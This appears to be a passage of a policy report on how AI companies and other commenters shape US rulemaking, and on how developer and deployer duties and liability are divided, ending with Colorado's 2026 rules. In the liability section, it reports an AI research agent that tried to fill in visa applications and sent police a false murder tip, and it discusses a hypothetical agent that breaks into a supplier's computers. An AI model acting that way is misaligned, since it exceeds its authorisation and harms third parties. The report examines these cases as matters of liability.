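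The result is evidence against the simple view that AI companies overwhelm officials with scientific references. It is weaker evidence against Wagner's theory, because comparing letters of equal length removes differences in volume, which the theory is about. In the study's model, expected citations grow with a letter's length raised to the power of 1.26 (assuming natural logarithms), so doubling the length multiplies them by about 2.4. A business letter about twice as long as a civil society letter would therefore be expected to cite as many sources. The comparison does not show which group writes longer letters.

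Citations also don't reflect information that only a developer has. A company that describes its own error rates, or how much of its model customers can see, has nothing to cite, and outsiders cannot check what it says. Tran and colleagues also left out the studies and reports that commenters attached to their letters. A letter with only two footnotes could therefore still dominate the technical discussion in a docket.

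More than half of the commenters in the study cited their own organisation at least once, but 38 of them produced 55 per cent of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, so Tran and colleagues attribute the risk of information capture to a few organisations rather than to industry as a whole. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. That share is based on only 117 citations, and preprints are common in AI, where they made up 42 per cent of all the research that commenters cited.

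The study measured the evidence commenters supplied, not what officials did with it. A company letter with four sources may have changed the agency's mind while a civil society letter with nine had no effect.

### The threat of a lawsuit

A comment letter can be the first step in a lawsuit. US courts generally hear challenges only from parties that commented, and only on points they raised in enough detail for the agency to answer. Wagner notes that industry lawyers advise their clients to "build the best record" they can. A careful company includes every argument it might need later.

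Officials can read a comment letter as a preview of the arguments they may face in court. Wagner writes that most courts defer to the EPA on technical questions, but some examine its decisions much more closely, and an agency can't know in advance which judges it will get. The agency therefore prepares for strict judges by collecting more material and answering minor points at length. Officials may find it easier to concede a disputed provision than to defend it.

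In 2011, in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that would have let shareholders who had held at least 3 per cent of a company's shares for three years put their own board candidates in the company's voting materials. Two business associations, the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce, had sued. The court held that the SEC had failed to assess the rule's economic effects properly and had not answered substantial problems that commenters raised. The following year, SEC staff issued new guidance on economic analysis. An official who later receives a letter from the same associations, with a consultant's cost estimate attached, will understand the risk of a lawsuit even if the letter doesn't mention one.

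The evidence that such threats change rules is mostly indirect. Agencies in Shapiro's sample rejected nearly all claims that they lacked legal power, and Libgober and Rashin found few threats in comments on financial rules. Both findings are consistent with threats influencing officials earlier, when they were deciding what to propose, but also with threats having very little effect.

Both companies and public interest groups sue over rules. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, followed 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from their early development to the years after publication. They found petitions or lawsuits against 20 of the final rules. Industry alone challenged nine, public interest groups alone challenged four, and both challenged the other seven. The records are probably incomplete, but by this count the two sides were closer to equal in court than at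 any earlier stage.

Some scholars see courts as a protection against capture. The conclusion of a Tobin Project volume on capture lists judicial review and notice and comment among the defences against it, and argues that past claims of capture "have often been greatly exaggerated". Wagner argues that these defences are weakest where people need them most. For example, a charity that dropped out of a rulemaking before filing its objections generally has no claim it can take to court.

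### Contacts before the draft and after the final rule

If agencies concede points in advance, the evidence should lie in the months or years before the draft. Wagner and colleagues counted the contacts the EPA logged in its docket for each air-toxics rule. Before the draft appeared, the agency averaged 84 informal contacts with industry, including meetings, calls and letters, compared with nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Its formal requests for information produced another 86 written exchanges with companies. The informal contacts alone were more than double the number of comments that arrived later.

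The EPA wanted many of these contacts with industry. One official told the political scientist Cary Coglianese that without industry's help the staff would be "looking at various textbooks and writing rules that are ridiculous". A manager at a regulated company described spending nine months turning the firm's design and operating practices into a 300-page document that included a draft regulation and technical data. The company gave it to the agency before officials had really started work, and the manager recalled that it had "a tremendous impact". Once an agency adopts such a text as its starting point, everyone else has to use the comment period to argue for changes to it.

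Public interest groups put their effort into making the EPA issue these rules on time and had little part in deciding the content. They commented on fewer than half of the 90 rules, while industry commented on all of them and sent 81 per cent of the comments. Most of the changes the EPA then made to its drafts favoured business.

These figures are better evidence of access than of influence. The EPA did not have to log early contacts, although former staff indicated that its logs did not favour one side. No text existed from before the first meetings, so Wagner and colleagues could not measure how the contacts altered the draft. They also assumed that any change that weakened a rule came from industry, because the EPA's explanations seldom named the companies. Their coders sometimes disagreed about how to classify a change, and one measure had a reliability score of only 0.36, below the usual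 standard of about 0.75.

Alex Acs and Coglianese studied whether business lobbying discourages agencies from proposing rules. Their study, described in The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*, covered 69 federal agencies from 2008 to 2014. When business lobbying of an agency rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, the agency issued about 25 per cent fewer proposals. The pattern also held for proposals that the agencies considered significant. Acs and Coglianese call this a chilling effect.

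Acs and Coglianese also found that an agency was nearly certain to withdraw a published draft if businesses had spent heavily on lobbying it before the draft appeared and then opposed the draft in their comments. Older lobbying mattered less. They infer that lobbying intimidates agencies because it shows how willing and able a company is to fight in Congress, the White House or the courts. On this view, two identical letters can have different effects, depending on how much their senders lobbied in the preceding months.

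The study found that agencies proposed fewer rules after heavy lobbying, but something else may explain the association. For example, an agency that has lost political support might both attract lobbyists and propose fewer rules. Timing is a less likely explanation, because companies have the most reason to lobby when an agency is about to regulate them, which should lead to more proposals after heavy lobbying.

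Regulators preparing rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US response to the financial crisis, also met mostly with the industry. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec examined their contacts on the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit, and found that roughly nine in ten were with banks, their trade associations and their law firms. Thousands of people outside the industry had sent comments, but most of these were form letters, which give officials little information they can use.

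A rule can change again when the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews it. Haeder and Yackee measured these changes by using plagiarism-detection software to compare the version an agency submitted with the version that emerged from review. The changes were larger when groups had hired experienced lobbying firms, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. The centre, which campaigns for stronger regulation, found in its own 2011 count of OIRA meetings that regulated industries supplied 65 per cent of participants and public interest groups 12 per cent. Rules discussed at a meeting were 29 per cent more likely to change.

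The centre concludes that OIRA tends to favour deregulation. Lobbyists may also ask for meetings about the rules most likely to change anyway, which would produce the same figures. This would not as easily explain why business groups had an advantage when they lobbied unopposed, because public interest groups that lobbied unopposed had none.

The contacts continue after the agency publishes the final rule. The EPA revised about 70 per cent of the air-toxics rules at least once, and it revised those rules an average of five times each. It made most of these changes without notice and comment. Wagner and colleagues could not establish who had prompted most of the revisions, but a company that fails to remove a duty during the comment period may still get an extension or an exemption later.

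### Allied voices

Officials may take agreement among organisations with different interests as a sign that a point is sound. Golden's early study found that agencies tended to make a change when commenters agreed on it. A company therefore has a reason to get others to write too.

*Hall of Mirrors*, by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, matched donations from the charitable foundations of large US companies with comments on federal rules. After a non-profit received a donation, it became more likely to comment on the same rules as the donor company. Its letters also resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' letters did. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer in wording to the company's own letter.

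A donation can have this effect without changing anyone's opinion. Companies may give to groups that already agree with them, and the money may just pay for the staff time to write a letter. An official who didn't know about the donation would still think the company and the group were independent of each other. The last of the three findings is the least secure, since shared wording doesn't show agreement.

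Trade associations speak openly for their members, so the same position can reach the docket once from the association and again from each company. In the AI dockets, associations cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses did in letters of equal length, and government documents 2.3 times as often, but they cited research about equally often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on informal sources and leave the legal and regulatory arguments to their associations.

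The evidence that this repetition works is mixed. Yackee and Yackee found that submitting a larger share of the comments helped business, but trade associations had no clear advantage at the SEC. Hidden funding also makes citations harder to compare, because Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by type of organisation, not by funder. A non-profit that depends on an AI company's donations therefore counts as civil society.

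### How AI companies reach officials

Little of this research concerns AI companies. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to map their channels of influence. It draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mainly in the United States. The researchers showed the experts a list of possible channels and asked which were most relevant to AI policy.

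| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing policy through the researchers and institutions that companies fund | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
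| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policy through press coverage | 7 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

The numbers are counts of interviews in which each channel came up, not measures of how well it works. The sample was small, the researchers recruited partly through people they knew, and they did not invite anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

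Only one expert raised information overload, the channel closest to Wagner's theory, citing the many industry comments on a voluntary risk framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. In early 2024, there were few draft AI rules for companies to overload with comments. Experts in nine interviews described the opposite tactic, withholding information. One cited OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. Withholding may matter more than volume in disputes over who should test a system, because a deployer that doesn't know how the model works can't easily show that it is unable to run a test.

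Several interviewees said that companies tried to steer regulation towards particular uses of AI and away from general-purpose models. A researcher in AI ethics described the companies' message to officials about uses such as surveillance as "you should regulate it away from us because that's not our thing". Another expert called the appearance of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence". Two others said that large companies may have more control over their trade associations' decisions, so what looks like the position of a whole sector may be the view of a few firms.

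*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture. Pairs of researchers looked for them in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common involved shaping public debate and breaking or contesting existing laws. The paper also describes a new super PAC, a political committee that can spend without limit on elections, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. In 2024, only four of Wei's interviewees had named donations and gifts as an important channel.

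The method favours tactics that journalists notice. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 Reuters articles they found by systematic search, which ended in March 2025. The list of tactics has no separate entry for comment letters. The two people who labelled each article initially chose identical labels for 21 of the 100 and had no label in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

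Disputes over AI duties also differ from the cases most of this research covers. The air-toxics study compared companies with public interest groups, but a duty to test hiring software can set a developer against employers, who have their own lawyers, lobbyists and trade associations. A large bank that deploys AI can answer a developer's letter point by point, while a small clinic or school district may not know the docket exists. The advantage these studies describe is therefore likely to matter most when the duty would fall on many small deployers, each with too little at stake to hire an expert.

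Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak rules in the future. A policy executive at a European think tank gave the example of shifting requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to deployers. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a result against the public interest, so shifting a duty to deployers after a developer's comment letter counts as capture only if it leaves the public worse off.

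## The arguments for placing duties on deployers, and the replies

A company's proposal to move a duty from developers to deployers can be good advice even when it suits the company. If deployers can do the job better or more cheaply, the public gains from the change. The arguments in the letters therefore deserve an answer on their merits.

Two federal inquiries collected many of these arguments. In April 2023 NTIA asked the public 34 questions about how to hold companies accountable for their AI systems. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, and an employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves. Of the roughly 175 from organisations, industry sent 48 per cent, non-profit advocacy groups 37 per cent, and universities and other research bodies 15 per cent.

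In February 2025 the White House asked for views on its planned AI Action Plan and received 10,068 responses. In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied 45 of the responses closely and used a language model to sort the whole set. After discarding 485 as vague or off-topic, they counted 16 responses from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". The last group includes individuals, charities and universities, but also nearly every trade association and companies such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. The counts therefore can't show whether firms that buy AI disagree with firms that sell it, and the letters the study quotes are more useful for that.

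Neither inquiry included a draft rule, so the commenters mostly argued about principles. The same arguments appear in later letters about Colorado's 2026 rules and in European Commission consultations.

### Deployers know how a system is used

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, told NTIA that regulators should focus on operators, its word for deployers, "because operators make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA 2023), which represents more than 450 companies, told NTIA that the agencies already overseeing each sector should choose the requirements, and that a system's intended use should usually determine whether it counts as high-risk. Google made a similar point in 2025 by contrasting autocorrect with software in an emergency room.

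It is hard to dispute that the size of the risk depends on how a product is used. A transcription error that is a nuisance in meeting minutes can be dangerous in a prescription. A developer that sells the same transcription product to an office and a hospital can't decide for both how carefully a person should check the output.

However, a deployer can know where a system will be used without knowing how well it works. An employer knows that some of its applicants are deaf, but it doesn't know how many deaf speakers were in the training recordings or how the software performed on them. NTIA credited developers with "privileged knowledge" of this kind. Its *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) reported that commenters saw lack of access to AI system components as one of the chief barriers to accountability.

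The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's largest business lobby, accepted in its letter that a company might need records of a generative model's data sources, weights and changes for its own internal reviews. It added that companies would probably treat much of this information as proprietary and keep it out of any reporting requirement. If a rule made the deployer responsible for the model's results while that information stayed private, the deployer would be responsible for something it could not examine.

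The claim that operators make the important decisions can also misrepresent who had control. Suppose software marks 350 of a recruiter's 400 interviews as weak, and she spends half a minute on each of those before clicking "reject". On paper she made every decision, but she could not see why any score was low and had no time to find out. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a worker in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A rule that requires deployers to provide human oversight, and requires nothing of developers, can put many employees in that position.

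*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defences that users can check the summaries for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. Google both built and operated the summaries, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between two companies. But it did have to decide how much checking a company can leave to the reader, and the same question arises when a vendor tells an employer to verify every score.

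### Developers cannot foresee or see every use

A company that releases a general-purpose model can't list everything people will do with it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz concluded from this in 2025 that the government should "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors" and avoid regulating developers based on speculation. NTIA accepted the factual part of this argument, agreeing that nobody can identify every risk before release and that people use systems in ways their makers never intended.

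Other commenters also started from the fact that uses are hard to predict, and asked for more testing. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was then testing models for dangerous abilities, told NTIA that testing a model under the terms of its intended use was not enough. It wanted evaluators to attack the model and retrain it, as a hostile user might. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned that audits before release can miss how a system behaves in a particular setting. Unpredictable uses therefore give developers a reason to test more widely and deployers a reason to keep monitoring the system after release.

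Developers can also foresee many risks. The Chamber thought a developer's instructions should equip customers to deal with "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks. A firm that sells interview scoring can foresee that deaf people will apply for jobs, though it can't foresee that one customer will record its interviews next to a printing press.

How much a developer can see depends on how it supplies the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers handles every customer's requests. Privacy terms may limit what its staff can look at, but the company can still notice the same failure across a hundred customers, each of whom would take it for a one-off, and fix it for all of them at once. A company that lets people download its model, as Meta did with the one HireVue runs, sees none of these requests. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it. The argument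 from invisibility is therefore much stronger for downloadable models than for hosted ones.

Deployers also lack some of the information they would need to meet their duties. At a banking conference in November 2026, panelists discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as purchases on a person's behalf. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A rule requiring banks to catch unauthorised purchases would achieve little unless another firm had to send the shopper's instructions along with the payment.

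### Customers change the systems they buy

A developer can test the version it ships, but a customer may then retrain it on their own data. NTIA noted that such changes can reduce or worsen the dangers in the original model. It seems unfair to hold a developer responsible for a system that somebody else has altered.

The Chamber accepts this within limits. In its letter, it told NTIA that developers should not be able to "completely shift the burden of accountability to deployers" when the deployer uses the system "as intended and as instructed". A 2025 Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would divide responsibility similarly. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), developers could face claims for defective design, for failure to warn and under strict liability, while deployers could be liable for unauthorised modifications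 or misuse.

This argument does not apply to customers who leave the product unchanged, and the changes others make vary widely. An employer that raises the pass mark does not affect the software's transcription errors, but one that retrains the speech model may change them completely. A rule can require only the second employer to repeat the accuracy test.

The words "as instructed" also give power to whoever writes the instructions. A vendor could warn customers not to use its scores for people with unusual speech, or tell them to have a person watch every recording in full. Hardly any employer that buys automated scoring intends to watch every recording, so most customers would be in breach from the first day. The Chamber partly anticipated this problem. It wanted a requirement that the instructions be detailed enough for customers to test for bias, train their staff and supervise the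 system, but somebody would still have to judge whether a busy customer could follow them.

### Contracts can divide the risk

Companies in a supply chain can settle many of these questions by contract. One firm can agree to test and another to pay certain claims, and when the technology changes they can revise those terms faster than a government can amend a regulation. The Chamber asked NTIA to help the industry draft non-binding model clauses for "fairly sharing accountability efforts". SIIA wanted the government to treat legal liability as a separate subject from AI accountability. In its 2025 letter, IBM was more willing to have public policy divide responsibility, and asked for "clear differentiations between obligations for developers and deployers".

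A rejected job applicant is not a party to the contract between the employer and the AI vendor and has no say in its terms. Neither company suffers all the harm of wrongly rejecting her, so even if both are well informed, they could rationally agree on a cheap test that misses the errors that affect her.

Contract terms also depend on bargaining power. A large hospital group may negotiate warranties and access to test results, while a rural clinic accepts the vendor's standard terms, which often cap what the vendor will pay. For example, a clinic might pay $6,000 a year for a diagnostic tool under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If a patient whom the tool misdiagnosed wins $2 million from the clinic, the clinic can recover only $6,000 from the vendor. If the clinic then goes bankrupt, the patient never receives most of the money, and the developer, which could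 have corrected the fault, loses almost nothing.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* addresses both problems. It has a separate title on "unconscionable liability limitations". According to the National Law Review, the bill would also let a deployer ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. The deployer would remain in the case if the developer had gone bankrupt or could not be brought to court, which would give the victim a better chance of being compensated.

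Another way to deal with deployers who can't pay is to stop relying on them for compensation. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, compares ordinary liability for harm done by AI agents with two alternatives. One gives companies immunity if they take precautions such as outside audits and disclosure. The other is a no-fault scheme that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A no-fault scheme would help the clinic's patient, but it would give the developer little reason to correct the tool unless the developer's contributions to the scheme rose with the harm its products caused.

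### Upstream duties burden open models and small firms

Investors in start-ups object most strongly to holding developers liable. In its 2025 letter, the venture capital firm True Ventures opposed "onerous liability regimes designed to hold developers financially responsible for downstream harms" because start-ups can't afford large compliance budgets. It called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups".

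Developers of open models, which anyone can download, also argue that they typically earn nothing from each use, so they can't build the cost of lawsuits into a price, and that they can't recall copies already in circulation. Meta and IBM also presented openness as a benefit to others. IBM argued that when more people can examine a model, they are more likely to find and repair its biases and weaknesses. If a law made an open developer pay for every harmful use, some developers would probably stop releasing models.

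This is a good argument against unlimited liability, but a weaker one against other duties. The cost of liability grows with the number of people who use the model, while the cost of testing it once and publishing the results stays the same. Openness also partly addresses the complaint that deployers can't check what they buy, because a customer with a copy of the model can run its own tests if it has the staff. The customer may still know nothing about the training data.

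Deployers can be small too. A start-up with 500 customers may have more money and expertise than most of them, so removing a duty from one small developer can shift it to hundreds of smaller clinics, shops and schools. Regulators can protect start-ups in other ways, such as lighter duties for firms below a certain size.

Some developers also accept duties for themselves. Anthropic told the White House in 2025 that developers like itself should have to test their systems if evidence emerges of critical national security risks. That duty would fall mainly on companies with large budgets.

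### An illustration with 500 deployers

Lawyers and economists often ask which party is the least-cost avoider, the one that can prevent a given harm most cheaply. The answer can differ from one duty to the next, even for a single product.

Suppose a developer sells interview-scoring software to 500 employers, and somebody has to test how accurately it transcribes different groups of speakers. The developer already has recordings, engineers and access to the model, and can run the test once for $200,000. Each employer would have to recruit speakers and hire a consultant, which would cost $20,000. Somebody also has to check whether the pass mark each employer chooses shuts out one group of its applicants. An employer can do this for $3,000, but the developer can't do it because it has neither the pass marks nor the applicants' records.

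| Duty | Cost to the developer | Cost to the deployers | Least-cost avoider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy for different groups of speakers | $200,000 once | $20,000 each, $10 million in total | Developer |
| Check the effect of the pass mark | Impossible | $3,000 each, $1.5 million in total | Deployer |

If a rule places both duties on the employers, they spend $11.5 million in total, or $23,000 each. If it gives the accuracy test to the developer and the pass-mark check to the employers, the total is $1.7 million. Even if the developer recovers the cost of its test through higher prices, each employer pays only $3,400. A rule that places duties only on the developer costs $200,000, but nobody checks the pass marks.

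The arguments in the letters change the cost estimates but don't always change which arrangement is cheaper. Suppose 100 employers retrain the software, so the developer's test no longer holds for them and each has to repeat it. That adds $2 million and brings the total to $3.7 million, still less than a third of the cost of leaving everything to the employers. The developer's test stops saving money only when 490 of the 500 employers retrain.

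The number of customers matters more. If a start-up has four customers, those customers can test for $80,000 in total, while the start-up would spend $200,000. With ten customers the costs are equal. The small developers' argument therefore holds when they sell to a few capable firms, but stops holding as they gain customers.

Without a rule, contracts may not produce the cheaper arrangement. No single employer would pay the developer $200,000 for a test the employer could run itself for $20,000. The developer could test without being asked and charge every employer $400 more, and it would if employers cared enough about accuracy to pay. Some would, because they lose good candidates when the software misunderstands them. But much of the harm falls on applicants, who don't choose the software, so employers may well prefer to save the $400.

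The illustration assumes that the two kinds of accuracy test are equally good, which is unlikely. The developer's test would cover more speakers, while 500 local tests might catch problems with particular rooms and microphones. The illustration also assumes that an employer can buy a test for $20,000, which is impossible if the vendor's terms forbid customers to examine the software.

Explaining scores to applicants and monitoring the results require work from both the developer and the deployer, as HireVue's arrangements with employers show. Liability is harder to assign. It works best when it falls on whichever company neglected the duty that would have prevented the harm, but an outsider may not be able to tell which one that was without seeing both companies' records.

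### Divisions within industry

Savings of this size give employers, banks and hospitals good reason to ask that duties move to developers. The Chamber, for example, did so in its letter to NTIA. It speaks for companies in every sector, most of which will use AI without building it. It said developers should have to give adequate instructions, and that for riskier uses a developer might certify the standards it follows. It also had strong reservations about mandatory outside audits, which builders and users of AI can agree to oppose.

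Individual companies that buy AI were less direct in 2025, at least in the passages that Carvão and colleagues quote. JPMorgan Chase described its "thorough, well-established risk and control framework". Johnson & Johnson asked for voluntary standards in healthcare, and PepsiCo wrote about training workers and deploying AI responsibly. In these passages, none of the companies asked the government to move a duty to developers.

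Large companies of this kind may have mixed interests. A big bank builds some of its own models, so a duty on developers could fall on the bank too. Smaller deployers would gain far more from such a duty, but they are less likely to follow a docket. Only three of the 45 responses that Carvão and colleagues studied closely came from individual companies outside technology and investment, so these responses are weak evidence of what most deployers want.

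Technology companies also disagreed among themselves. IBM and Microsoft favoured documentation and voluntary, risk-based standards, while Andreessen Horowitz attacked compliance regimes as a threat to small developers. Carvão and colleagues conclude that industry "does not speak with one voice", although nearly all of it wanted light regulation. Outside industry, Consumer Reports asked NTIA to recommend rigorous independent testing of high-risk systems by both developers and deployers, which would prevent either from shifting responsibility to the other.

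### How NTIA weighed the comments

NTIA drew its reasons for holding both developers and deployers accountable from the comments. It found "good reasons to vest accountability with AI system developers", who make critical decisions early, have information that others need for disclosures, and may be best placed to manage certain risks. It added that some systems should not go into use until an independent party has evaluated them. It also found good reasons to hold deployers accountable, because the setting and the way a system is used affect what it does to people.

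The agency cited a comment from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, as support for the view that deployers matter. Its own conclusion left out the comment's further claim that regulators should look at deployers rather than developers. The comment would count as a success if we traced citations, although comparing the request with the outcome shows that it mostly failed.

Nearly half of the organisations that commented were from industry, so the result is some evidence that the larger bloc of letters does not decide the outcome. The evidence is weak, because the report imposed no duties and NTIA could agree with everyone without much consequence. The least-cost avoider test requires an estimate of what any duty would cost each party, and NTIA did not make one. According to NTIA, disclosure makes a company accountable only if regulators, courts or customers can act on what they learn.

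### Who pays when an AI agent causes harm

In October 2026 the argument shifted from testing and documentation to who should pay for damage. Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal research agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder (Kahn 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*). On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to disclose such incidents at once and repair the damage. Anthropic had both built and run the agent, so nobody could dispute which company was responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer runs the agent.

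The Trump administration has resisted new safety rules and prefers to rely on lawsuits. This puts it at odds with the investors who wrote to it about liability in 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has also argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

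Existing law may leave no one responsible when an AI agent causes harm. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that few precedents settle who owes damages for a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. Both the developer and the user shape what an agent does, so each can blame the other. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when software acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

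Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes two proposals in Congress. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The other, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would hold developers strictly liable, meaning they would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

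In a hypothetical case, a retailer tells an agent to find cheaper suppliers, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to read its price list. Under the senators' approach, the supplier would have to argue that the developer's safeguards were inadequate, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Under Trahan's draft, the supplier could skip that argument. Under the AI LEAD Act, the retailer could also be liable if it had misused the agent or switched off the safeguards without permission.

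Strict liability therefore answers the complaint that outsiders can't see inside a model. Its weakness is that if the developer pays for every harm, a retailer that could have prevented the break-in described above with a simple restriction on the agent's access has less reason to do so. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by keeping deployers liable for their own carelessness.

Europe faces the same gap. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed it with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, after a proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn. In the United States, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, found in December that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

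Kahn raises a drawback of strict liability that the 2023 and 2025 letters barely mentioned. Besides discouraging open models, it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for a customer's mistakes has a reason to stop selling the model and offer the finished service itself, such as recruitment or bookkeeping. There would then be no separate deployer to blame, but employers and clinics would have fewer independent suppliers to choose from.

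## Colorado's 2026 rules on automated decisions

The companies that wrote to NTIA and the White House were arguing about duties that did not yet exist, but in Colorado they have been arguing over the wording of duties that take effect on 1 January 2027. The state published two drafts eight weeks apart and took letters before and after each, so anyone can compare a request with the text before and after it.

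### From a duty of care to a duty to disclose

In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on both developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis convened a working group to address objections to it, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports that a replacement law, SB 26-189, incorporates several of the group's recommendations. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

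According to the law firm Davis Polk, the replacement omits the duty of reasonable care and the mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The remaining duties are mostly to pass on information, and none of those listed here requires anyone to test the software. A developer must give deployers documents covering the software's intended uses, its known limitations, the categories of data it was trained on and instructions for use. A deployer must tell people that it uses the software, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, let people correct wrong personal data, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable.

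These duties apply only to "covered" ADMT. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' updates, describes this as software that an organisation uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about hiring, lending, housing, insurance or health care. If an employer's use of a tool does not materially influence a hiring decision, the employer owes the applicant nothing under the Act.

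According to a Chinese-language news report (葉 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*), the Act also makes developers and deployers share liability in proportion to their fault when ADMT leads to discrimination and someone sues under the state's anti-discrimination law. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as intended and the software materially influenced the decision. If a court awarded a rejected applicant $100,000 and attributed 70 per cent of the fault to the developer's poor transcription and 30 per cent to the employer's pass mark, the developer would pay $70,000. It would probably pay nothing if its documents had ruled out using the software for hiring, so its list of unsuitable uses is also evidence in its defence.

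People can't sue under the Act itself. The Attorney General enforces it, and until 2030 a company generally gets 60 days to correct a violation unless the violation was deliberate or repeated.

The legislature made the largest change in who bears responsibility, and also decided how fault is divided, before the Attorney General opened a rulemaking docket. No letter in the docket can therefore have caused either change. Companies may well have pressed lawmakers or the working group for both, but the docket is the wrong place to look for evidence of that.

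### The letters before the first draft

The Act requires the Attorney General to write rules on the explanation that follows an unfavourable decision and on human review. It allows, but does not require, rules on the meaning of "materially influence", as the Colorado Attorney General (2026) noted in a paper of questions for the public.

Technology companies wrote mainly through their associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) asked for a threshold closer to California's, which covers only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The Consumer Technology Association wanted a clear definition with objective indicators and examples. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026) proposed that the Act not cover decisions in which a person uses independent judgment,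 "even if they frequently agree with the ADMT's recommendation".

In letters dated 13 July, CCIA and the Chamber both gave the example of a forecasting system that predicts a shift will need 40 workers without choosing which ones, and both asked the state to exclude such systems. The Act excludes a conversational AI product only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit such use. In nearly the same words, both associations asked the state to confirm that a customer's "independent configuration or intent" would not end the developer's exclusion. Under that reading, if an employer ignored the terms and used a chatbot to rank applicants, the employer, but not the chatbot's developer, would have duties under the Act.

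The overlap suggests a shared draft or shared members, so an official should probably not count the two letters as separate evidence that the problem is serious. The August draft had no rule on the chatbot exclusion, and the Chamber repeated the request in September.

In their joint letter, *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), the consumer and privacy groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay supported the Act's own definition of "materially influence". They said an employer should not escape the Act by having a person serve as a final "rubber stamp", and they reminded the state that lawmakers had already amended the law heavily to ease the burden on business.

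NetChoice (2026), an association of internet companies, told the state that its members would be both developers and deployers, so the docket does not divide neatly between the two. SIFMA, the association of US securities firms and asset managers, represented deployers most clearly, since its members mostly use automated decision tools to make decisions about customers and staff.

### Developers, midstream developers and vendors

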